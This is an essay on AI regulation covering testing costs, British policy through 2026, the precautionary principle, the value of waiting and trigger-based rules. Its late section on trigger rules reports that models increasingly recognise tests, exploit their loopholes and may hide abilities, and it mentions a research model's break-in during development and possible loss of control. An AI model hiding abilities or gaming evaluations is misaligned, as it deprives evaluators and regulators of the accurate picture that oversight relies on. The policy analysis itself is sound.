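### A worked example

The benefits are much harder to count than the costs. The following figures are round assumptions for illustration, not estimates.

Ten developers each spend $50 million a year on compulsory testing, so the total cost is $500 million. That is generous, since each developer would spend more than three times the whole budget of CAISI, the American government's testing body. The disaster that testing might prevent would cost $1 trillion, a little under 1% of what the world produces in a year. Testing breaks even when the cut in the yearly chance of disaster, multiplied by the loss, equals the cost:

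cut in yearly chance = $500 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points

Testing would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a disaster from 1% a year to 0.95%, which is one fewer disaster every 2,000 years.

What counts as a proportionate response depends on the size of the possible loss. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, estimated that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could temporarily add over £30 billion (about $39 billion at $1.30 to the pound) to government borrowing, according to SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025). This can serve as a lower figure, though borrowing is only part of what such an attack would cost. For a higher figure, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, counting deaths and illness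 as well as lost output.

| Loss from one disaster | Cut in yearly chance needed to cover $500 million | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| $39 billion (British infrastructure attack, borrowing only) | 1.3 percentage points | 1 in 80 |
| $1 trillion | 0.05 percentage points | 1 in 2,000 |
| $16 trillion (covid-19 in the United States) | 0.003 percentage points | 1 in 32,000 |

How much a testing law reduces the risk depends on two guesses: how likely a disaster is without testing, and what share of such disasters testing would prevent. Suppose a supporter of the law believes that the chance of a $1 trillion disaster is 1% a year and that testing would prevent a fifth of them. The benefit is then worth $2 billion a year, four times the law's annual cost of $500 million. A sceptic who agrees about the cost, the size of the loss and the quality of the tests, but puts the chance of disaster at 0.01% a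 year, would value the benefit at $20 million a year, or 4% of the cost.

Experience can't yet settle which of them is right. No AI disaster on this scale has happened in the nearly four years since OpenAI released GPT-4. Even if the yearly chance of one had stayed constant, four years without a disaster would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any yearly chance up to about 53%. Lowering that limit to 0.05% would take around 6,000 years without a disaster. And the chance surely hasn't stayed constant, because developers release more capable models every few months.

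The cost is also uncertain. If the 30-day wait deprived users of $5 billion a year in useful work, the total cost would be $5.5 billion and the break-even point would rise elevenfold, to 0.55 percentage points. Testing might also reduce ordinary harm. SCL reports a government-published estimate that significant cyberattacks cost the British economy about £14.7 billion a year. If testing cut that by 3%, the savings would cover the $500 million even if it prevented no catastrophe. Nobody has shown that testing would have this effect, but researchers could at least try to measure it.

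### When the binding measure is the proportionate one

These sums compare testing with no testing, but in Britain and the United States the alternative to a law is voluntary testing. Suppose nine of the ten developers would submit their models anyway. A law would then add only the tenth developer's $50 million to the cost. If that developer is no riskier than the rest, the law also adds a tenth of the benefit, so it delivers as much per dollar as testing all ten. But a company that refuses testing may well be less careful than its rivals. If it accounted for half of the danger that tests could remove, the law would add half the benefit of testing for a tenth of the cost.

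High stakes can therefore justify compulsion at two of the four steps. They make even a small reduction in risk more valuable, which matters for the balance, and they make voluntary schemes a poorer substitute, which matters for necessity. If the worst a model could do were send out wrong electricity bills, it would be reasonable to test nine developers and trust the tenth, but if one model could help somebody start a pandemic, leaving one developer untested could defeat the purpose of the scheme. The case for compulsion is stronger still if the harm is irreversible, which is the particular concern of the precautionary principle.

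The same reasoning can justify far too much, because it is easy to imagine large losses. If the imagined loss were $100 trillion, a ban that cost the economy $50 billion a year would break even at the same 0.05 percentage points. The necessity step provides some protection, because a ban has to do substantially better than testing, not just better than nothing. The suitability step also helps. In *Bank Mellat* the court weighed the aim only "to the extent that the measure will contribute to its achievement", so a frightening scenario does not count in favour of a measure that would do little to prevent it.

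### Britain's approach from 2023 to 2026

The 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It described proportionate regulation as avoiding unnecessary burdens on businesses and regulators. This approach was sensible for many ordinary uses of AI. The medicines regulator knows more about diagnostic software than a new AI agency would. GPT-4 had also been released only two weeks earlier, so a law written that spring might have quickly become outdated.

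The approach suited frontier models less well, because no regulator was responsible for a general-purpose model before somebody put it to use. That was still true in 2026. According to UK Parliament's summary of the human rights committee's findings, British law applies mainly when somebody deploys an AI system, and regulators can neither test systems before release nor block them. The white paper carefully considered the burden of new rules, but a full proportionality test would also have required an assessment of whether the lighter approach would be effective.

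Both main British parties came to accept that AI would eventually need binding rules. In February 2024 the Conservative government said that every country would have to legislate at some point. Labour's manifesto that June promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and after winning the election Labour repeated the plan in the King's Speech in July. Heaton (2026) notes in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* that no bill had followed by September 2026. Britain instead built up the AI Security Institute, which now has more than 100 technical specialists but no legal powers over developers.

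Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026 and disbanded the science department, which had been in charge of AI policy, prompting questions in the House of Lords about his plans (Saran, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, 2026). Pressure for a law grew after the summer's incidents. Peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, 2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights argued in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the strict law it wanted need not harm economic growth. More than 70 MPs and peers had separately backed firmer regulation, as did OpenAI (TechRadar, *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*).

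Narayan resisted at first. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he told Labour's autumn conference he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, partly because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this claim was overstated, since a developer that copies unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but probably not a criminal charge.

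Copyright would fail the suitability step as a safety measure because it does not stop a company from training a model in California and selling it in Britain. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

By 12 October the government had changed its tone. Narayan told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on the companies to assess and manage the risks. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a speech in which he said "we will legislate wherever necessary". He still announced no AI bill. A week later the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords. Smith writes that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies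 anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refuse.

The amendment is narrower than the bill that Labour promised. It concerns the security of essential services, so it would apply to a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. It might not cover a model that could help a lone user make a pathogen. Yet Smith objects that the powers in this area are very broad, and that ministers introduced them too late for Parliament to have much chance to examine them.

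She is right that such a clause is hard to assess. A court or a legislator can't judge whether a duty to test is excessive without knowing which models it covers, how long the tests take and what happens afterwards. The government plans to settle the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. This gives Parliament less control but may give judges more, because British courts can usually quash regulations that violate human rights, including a company's right to its property, but cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

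In November the business committee still listed access to models, incident reporting and the power to halt a deployment as gaps in British law. It recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside more specific rules. The cyber bill is close to completion. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords will take up the Commons' response on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). The bill would require the organisations it regulates to report a serious incident within 24 hours and give a fuller account within 72.

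## When waiting is too risky: precaution, irreversible harm and lead time

Britain has now waited two and a half years for the AI bill that Labour promised. Some people see such a delay as prudent, because the government has had time to learn. Others think it could prove disastrous. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI could cause severe and irreversible harm.
2. That harm could arrive soon.
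3. Laws take a long time to work.
4. So governments must begin to act before anyone has proved that the harm will come.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that acting early does more good than harm. People rarely state this premise, and the best-known objection to precaution is directed at it.

### Harm that nobody can repair

The severity of a harm is not enough reason to regulate quickly. Plane crashes can kill hundreds of people at a time, yet flying became very safe partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators then changed the rules. That method fails if nobody can recover from the first accident.

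Some AI harms would be irreversible. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, people can copy them and no authority can get every copy back. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, no later law could undo the deaths. Loss of control, as the UN panel uses the term, is irreversible almost by definition.

People have so far contained the incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, so the claim about irreversible harm rests mostly on what more capable models might do. The claim is only that such harm *could* happen, which is hard to deny.

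The argument for urgency also applies only to pathogens, large-scale hacking and loss of control, and it gives little support to a hurried law on anything else. A biased hiring program, for example, can do serious damage, but its owner can correct it and a court can compensate the victims.

### How soon

Forecasters disagree about the timing by decades. In November 2026 much of the debate was about METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of earlier progress in one. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps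 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate is uncertain. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some independent support for a faster pace. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, all of which rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. The fourth, which allows a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration.

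The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its dates forward after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model gave a probability below 4% to the amount of AI-driven acceleration that they now infer from METR's report. The forecast could move back, since it moved this far largely because of one heavily redacted report.

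The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he predicts it by 2030. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause.

Sceptics can point to much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would beat nine in ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. In the spring, before METR's report, superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. In September the futurist Ramez Naam took a sceptical view of AI that improves AI in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026).

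The recent record favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give the 2047 date less weight, though accurate forecasts over 18 months are weak evidence about the last steps to full automation.

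Believers in imminent superintelligence tend to combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast it will get there, as Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. It is also possible to accept the first and doubt the second, which is roughly the position of the researcher Ege Erdil. In a November debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Yet he put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produced AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50% (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

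It is therefore reasonable, even on a fairly cautious view, to assume that very capable AI will arrive soon. The claim that such AI would lead to disaster is less well supported, because none of these dates is evidence for it.

### How long a law takes

The table shows how long several measures took from their first formal step to their first practical effect. The AI Security Institute measured that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every five months. The last column shows how much that length would grow in the time each measure took, if it kept doubling at that rate.

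| Measure | First step | Effect | Time taken | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive on Anthropic's models | Release of the models, 9 June 2026 | Models offline, June 2026 | Days | Almost none |
| Trump's order on model review | Signature, 2 June 2026 | Voluntary framework, 4 August 2026 | 2 months | 1.3 times |
| White House accord | Signature, 29 September 2026 | First deadlines, 31 December 2026 | 3 months | 1.5 times |
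| Japan's AI law | Bill, February 2025 | Full effect, September 2025 | 6 months | 2.3 times |
| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | Duties begin, January 2026 | 12 months | 5 times |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | Duties begin, August 2025 | 51 months | 1,200 times |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement begins, August 2026 | 63 months | 6,200 times |

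The growth figures are calculations rather than forecasts, and a model that can complete tasks a thousand times longer isn't a thousand times more dangerous. Still, a legislature that works at the EU's pace can't know what kind of AI its law will apply to. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, which lasted until 2024.

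The quick measures either required little, like Japan's law, or used existing powers, like the American directive. California looks fast partly because the count starts after its governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024 gives almost 23 months. Congress may be slower still. The Kill Switch Act has been pending for more than four months, and another bill, the SAFE AI Act, would add an 18-month delay.

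Whether a long lead time is a reason to start now depends on how the danger changes over time. If a disaster were equally likely every year, postponing a law by a year would add about a year of exposure, whether the law took two months or five years to work. Lead time matters when the danger is growing or will arrive around a particular date. Suppose a model that could cause a catastrophe arrives in January 2029. At California's pace, legislators could introduce a bill as late as January 2028, but at the EU's pace they should have started in October 2024. If the model arrives in 2047 instead, legislators at either pace could wait at least another 15 years.

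### What precaution requires

Governments that act on incomplete evidence often appeal to the precautionary principle. In its weak form, the principle is that a lack of certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a version limited to cost-effective measures. A government can accept the weak form and still decide that a particular law costs too much. Even the precautionary principle's best-known critic, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, calls the weak form sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002).

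The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. A developer would have to show that a model was safe, and the government could regulate it without showing that significant harm was likely. Sunstein objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation also creates risks.

Suppose a government holds back a new model for a year. The delay might stop someone from using the model to design a pathogen, but it might also deprive scientists of help with a vaccine, or hospitals of a tool that finds flaws in their software before criminals do. Nobody can prove that releasing the model or delaying it is safe, so a government that applies the strong principle consistently can't do either.

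Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the principle makes companies investigate the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt, but doesn't require zero risk or ignore trade-offs. Medicines are already regulated this way. The manufacturer pays for the trials, and the regulator then weighs the drug's benefits against its side effects.

This answers Sunstein's charge of paralysis, but only because the regulator does the weighing that the principle leaves out. Safety is also harder to prove for AI than for most drugs. A drug trial can measure whether patients recover, but no existing test can establish that a model will never evade human control, especially if the model can recognise the test. A developer that had to prove this might never succeed, so the burden of proof could amount to a ban.

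Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes a more flexible rule for risks that nobody can quantify. It gives the worst plausible outcome a weight, α, between 0 and 1, and the best outcome the remaining weight:

score = α × cost in the worst case + (1 − α) × cost in the best case

The best option is the one with the lowest score. Suppose regulation costs 10 whatever happens, while doing nothing costs 1,000 at worst and zero at best. If α is the weight given to the worst case, doing nothing scores 1,000α and regulation scores 10, so anyone who gives the worst case more than 1% of the weight should regulate.

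But if regulation could also end in a disaster costing 1,000, perhaps because a less careful rival took the lead, its score becomes 1,000α + 10(1 − α), which is worse than doing nothing for any α below 1. Sunstein's objection is strong in exactly this situation, where both options could lead to comparable catastrophes. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which disasters people consider plausible enough to count, and people can easily count only those that support their case.

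### What waiting is worth

Economists often ask what a government could learn by waiting. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered wild land whose value nobody yet knows. The owner can preserve it now and build later, but can't undo the building. If people will know more later, preserving the land has extra value because it keeps both choices open, even for an owner who doesn't mind taking risks.

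Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It disappears if the step is easy to reverse or there is nothing to learn. It is a reason to wait both for a developer about to publish a model's weights and for a legislature about to pass a law that nobody will repeal.

An example with invented figures shows when patience pays. Acting now costs 10 and prevents a disaster that would cost 1,000. The danger is real with 5% probability, so never acting would cost 50 on average, and acting now is clearly better than that. But the government can also wait for research to reveal the truth and then act only if the danger is real. The risk is that a real danger strikes first, which has a chance of q. On average, waiting costs:

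0.05 × (1,000q + 10(1 − q)) = 0.5 + 49.5q

The expected loss from waiting is below 10, the loss from acting now, only if q, the chance of being too late, is under about 19%. If the research is certain to finish in time, the expected loss from waiting is 0.5. If q is 50%, it is about 25, two and a half times the loss from acting now.

It would be a mistake to use Erdil's 20% for q. His figure is the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, whereas q is the chance that a danger, assuming it is real, does its damage before anyone can confirm it and respond. The threshold also moves a lot when the assumptions change:

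| Change to the example | Waiting is better while q is below |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| The danger is real with 1% probability | 100% |
| The danger is real with 20% probability | 4% |
| The disaster would cost 10,000 | 2% |
| There is an even chance that waiting teaches nothing, and the government then acts anyway | 10% |
| Action, early or late, prevents only half the damage | 39% |

Two people who agree about how fast AI is moving can thus disagree about waiting because one thinks the danger is 20 times as likely to be real. The case for waiting also depends on the government funding research in the meantime. Otherwise, it takes on the risk of waiting without the benefit.

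### Adopting a technology slowly

A government can allow a technology in some sectors and forbid it in others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, the damage is proportional to how powerful the technology has become, and some sectors that use it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people slightly more confident that none will come.

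A sector should switch when:

gain in output now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a real danger strikes, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt the technology first. Under reasonable conditions, adoption starts slowly and speeds up later.

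Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming a 20% chance that a new technology is dangerous and, if it is, an average of 20 years before disaster strikes. A disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the new technology couldn't switch back to the old one. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

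A better technology should spread more slowly, odd as that seems, because a more powerful one does more damage when something goes wrong and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of the total. Confidence that the technology is safe also grows slowly in this example, since a year without a disaster lowers the probability of danger only from 20% to 19.2%.

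The figures of 40 and 60 years depend on the model's assumptions and shouldn't be taken literally. In the model, the new technology starts out no better than the old one. If it starts out 50% better, the 40 years fall to about 29. People also learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology, an assumption Acemoglu and Lensman chose mainly for simplicity. They add that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. The model leaves out foreign rivals and covers only the use of a technology, whereas the Hugging Face break-in happened during development.

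Their result about companies depends less on the exact figures. A company bears only part of the damage it might cause, so it tends to adopt the technology too early. In the model, the government can improve on this by temporarily barring the technology from the sectors where it could do the most harm.

### When the rules are hard to undo

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

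Collingridge's dilemma assumes that people learn about harm mainly through use, and that control becomes harder as use spreads. AI only partly fits these assumptions. Developers can test for some dangerous abilities before release, and a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. The assumptions fit much better once thousands of people have downloaded a model.

Laws can also become entrenched. Companies hire staff to comply with them, and firms that have paid for compliance may not want new rivals to escape the cost. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, as environmental damage can. In the example above, acting now cost 10 whether or not the danger was real. Suppose instead that an early rule is badly designed and hard to repeal, so that it costs 30 if the danger is not real. Acting now then costs 29 on average, and waiting is better if q is below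 58%.

A rule that is easy to cancel has the opposite effect. If it costs 2 while research continues and another 8 only if the danger proves real, acting now costs 2.4 on average, and waiting is better only while q is below 4%. Legislators can come closer to this by giving a law an expiry date or by writing a trigger rule, which imposes a duty only once a stated condition is met. But a rule that is easy to cancel may also disappear too soon. Biden's order on safety tests lasted less than 15 months and ended before anyone had established whether the dangers were real.

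Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should favour radical efforts to keep options open. Some of the cheapest ways to do so restrict nobody at first. For example, a government can train inspectors, build secure testing laboratories, and pass emergency powers before it needs them.

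## How much evidence should come before a law

A government can train inspectors without proving that anyone is in danger, but it needs stronger evidence to justify a law that restricts companies. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and is hard to interpret. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, it may act only after the harm has occurred. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit.

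The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence about AI-generated media and cybersecurity, but the evidence on dangers from future abilities comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Legislators who demanded the same standard of proof for every AI law could regulate deepfakes today, but might be unable to regulate loss of control over AI systems until after it had happened.

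### The argument for waiting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for patience in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet: it may transform society, but over decades and under human control. Their argument has four main premises:

1. AI will change the world slowly, even if the models improve quickly.
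2. Slow change gives people time to notice harm and respond.
3. Nobody can put a credible probability on the worst outcomes.
4. Drastic restrictions would do damage if AI turned out to be normal.

They conclude that governments should reduce their own uncertainty and make society more resilient, rather than restrict AI on the assumption that superintelligence is coming.

The first premise rests on the difference between inventing a method and using it. Factory owners could buy electric motors for decades before they redesigned their buildings around them and output rose. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* stress a similar gap between AI models and useful products. Bengio and colleagues report that AI spread faster than the personal computer, but they also estimate that fewer than 10% of people use it across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Asking a chatbot a question once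 a week also involves far less change than reorganising a hospital. oliviahelens, who criticises Narayanan and Kapoor's view in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, still thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035.

The second premise is weaker because it depends on harm arising through use. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in did its damage during development, before it had any customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that Hugging Face's defences caught the intruders, which is the kind of resilience they recommend. That is reassuring about attacks of that size, but the same defences might not catch a much larger one.

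The third premise is largely right. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ enormously, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. But this makes an estimate of 0.01% as hard to support as one of 5%. The uncertainty weakens the case for a ban that depends on one number, and equally the case for confidently doing nothing.

For the fourth premise, Narayanan and Kapoor consider a policy of confining powerful models to a few approved companies. This would concentrate power, and if everyone depended on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all. It also might not stop misuse. A model asked to draft a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a user selling shoes from one stealing passwords, so an email filter is often the better defence. This argument works well for fraud but is less convincing for pathogens, since a vaccine takes far longer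 to produce than a spam filter.

The argument is also narrower than opponents of regulation sometimes suggest. A review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars recommend one another's work, notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to monitor how people use AI and how it fails, so they aren't arguing that governments should do nothing.

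### Laws that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof favours inaction, especially where evidence is hardest to get. Researchers can more easily count harms that have happened before than harms that haven't. Developers also hold much of the relevant information and choose what to disclose.

Casper and colleagues warn that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research in order to delay regulation. In 1969, five years after the US surgeon general had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, someone at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that doubt was the company's product. The works that Casper and colleagues cite from the AI debate include *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*, from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests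 in AI. The firm's financial interest doesn't make its argument wrong. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, because scientists had strong evidence by 1964 that cigarettes kill, and they have no comparable evidence on whether AI will escape human control.

The more useful part of the paper is its proposal that early laws should aim to produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such laws, including registers of models, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. A government can pursue any of these before it has settled how dangerous AI is. Aviation regulators require flight recorders even on planes they expect to land safely, because they want to know what happened if a plane crashes.

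Twenty researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, took a similar view in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025. They argued that policy should follow evidence and also help generate it, for example by encouraging tests before release, making companies' safety practices more transparent, monitoring harm afterwards and protecting outside researchers who look for faults. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, should help establish what experts agree on.

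Narayanan was one of the twenty, which suggests that the two camps are closer than their slogans imply. Both can accept a duty to give the government information. They still disagree about whether the government should restrict a model before it has that information, and a reporting law can't settle that disagreement.

### Discussion as a policy

Some governments prefer a measured public discussion to an early law. That choice is also a policy, and its drawbacks and results can be compared with those of legislation.

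Consultations and parliamentary inquiries are good at finding specific problems. Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took evidence and listed ten gaps, including weak protection for whistleblowers and too few safeguards before an irreversible release. But most people who respond to a consultation represent an organisation or already care strongly about the subject.

Citizens' assemblies try to correct for this by choosing members at random, giving them time with experts and asking for joint recommendations. In 2023 the British group Connected by Data convened 11 people for a People's Panel on AI around the Bletchley summit. Belgium brought together 60 people in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the EU's Council. Both groups produced sensible recommendations on a technical subject, but neither had much influence on the law. The Belgian panel first met after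 EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act.

A company gave the public more direct influence. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a small model on the results and found it less biased than a comparison model across nine social categories, with similar abilities. This was research, and Anthropic remained free to ignore the results. But it had the power to act on them and, unlike ministers in Belgium, had decided in advance to use them.

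People who favour calm discussion often fear that alarm produces bad laws. In 1999, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein called the mechanism an availability cascade. People repeat a vivid story, the danger starts to seem common, and politicians compete to respond. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 is the usual example. After several savage attacks, the government took the bill through the House of Commons in a day. The Act banned certain types of dog, yet hospital admissions for dog bites rose steeply over the following decades.

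Alarm can also produce laws that last. In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, Australia's governments agreed on strict national gun laws. Gun deaths fell, although researchers dispute how much of the fall the laws caused. An official committee had already recommended many of the same measures in 1990. These two cases suggest, but can't prove, that alarm helps a law pass and that the law's quality depends more on earlier preparation.

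Without a crisis, governments may act too late. A commentary in Cyber Daily describes Australian cybersecurity strategies that seemed strong but relied heavily on voluntary compliance, until major breaches led to tighter laws. In 2022 hackers stole the data of millions of customers from the telecoms company Optus and the insurer Medibank. By the end of that year, parliament had raised the maximum fine for serious privacy breaches from about A$2 million to at least A$50 million, an increase that years of calm discussion had not produced.

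Research on risk communication suggests that officials can be frank without causing panic. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers in 2015 and found that frightening messages moderately change people's attitudes and behaviour. The messages worked better if they also told people what they could do, and the researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range instead of a single figure reduced trust only slightly.

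Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of AI causing human extinction distracts people from its present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, such talk increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms. All these studies measured individuals soon after they read a message, so they are weak evidence of how legislators behave under months of pressure.

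### Trigger rules

A trigger rule lets legislators agree on a response before anyone is alarmed. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who later joined Anthropic, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under such a rule, a model that gains a specified dangerous ability must have specified safeguards, and the developer must delay the model if those safeguards aren't ready. OpenAI followed a voluntary rule of this kind when it paused training in August 2026 because of Astra's hacking ability.

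Trigger rules are attractive because people can support them while disagreeing about what AI models will be able to do. A sceptic who thinks that models will never help amateurs make biological weapons should expect the main duty never to apply. Someone who expects models to have that ability next year gets a law that is already in place when it arrives. The sceptic still has to accept the cost of testing and the chance that a faulty test will trigger the duty.

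Karnofsky's leading example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A law based on this example might work as follows (the numbers are invented).

1. Before release, the developer gives its model a set of questions about laboratory work. If the model does much worse than a trained biologist, testing ends.
2. If it does well, an independent evaluator recruits 100 people with little training. Half use the internet and half use the internet and the model. Each writes a plan for growing a harmless virus that stands in for a dangerous one.
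3. Biologists grade the plans without knowing who had the model. The trigger is an increase of 15 percentage points in the share of workable plans.
4. If the model reaches the trigger, the developer must block such requests, protect the weights from theft and refrain from publishing them. The evaluator checks the safeguards before release.

Suppose 5 of the 50 people without the model succeed, and 15 of the 50 people with it. The measured gain is 20 points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 35. Whether the model has reached the trigger depends on who has to prove what:

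| Measured gain | 95% confidence interval | Duty applies if the best estimate is at least 15 | Duty applies if the authority proves at least 15 | Duty applies unless the developer proves less than 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 5 to 35 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 points | −7 to 19 | No | No | Yes |

The evidence dilemma recurs on a smaller scale. An authority that had to prove its case would need roughly 460 people in each group, rather than 50, for a measured gain of 20 points to be enough. A law that doesn't set the standard of proof leaves much of the disagreement between the two sides unresolved.

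### What triggers can miss

Tests can miss some of a model's abilities, and Bengio and colleagues warn that test results before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Many recent improvements come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, so a model could pass in March and become dangerous in June with better tools. Setting the trigger below the dangerous level by a safety margin helps. At the doubling rate that Britain's AI Security Institute measured, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow by about half between tests three months apart, so the trigger would have to sit about a third below the dangerous level.

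A model that recognises a test is harder to deal with. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Exploiting a loophole can make a model look more capable than it is and set off the trigger early, which wastes money. A model that recognises a test may also hide an ability and never set off the trigger. Evaluators can compare the model's behaviour across different settings or retrain it to do its best, but neither method is guaranteed to work.

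Legislators also have to name the danger in advance when they write a trigger. Hardly anyone would have written a rule about agents turning an internal software service into a message board. Legislators can partly cover such surprises with a general duty to report unexpected behaviour. Computing power, which South Korea's law uses, is a simpler trigger, and developers can measure it before training starts. But it works less well as developers learn to get more ability from the same amount of computing.

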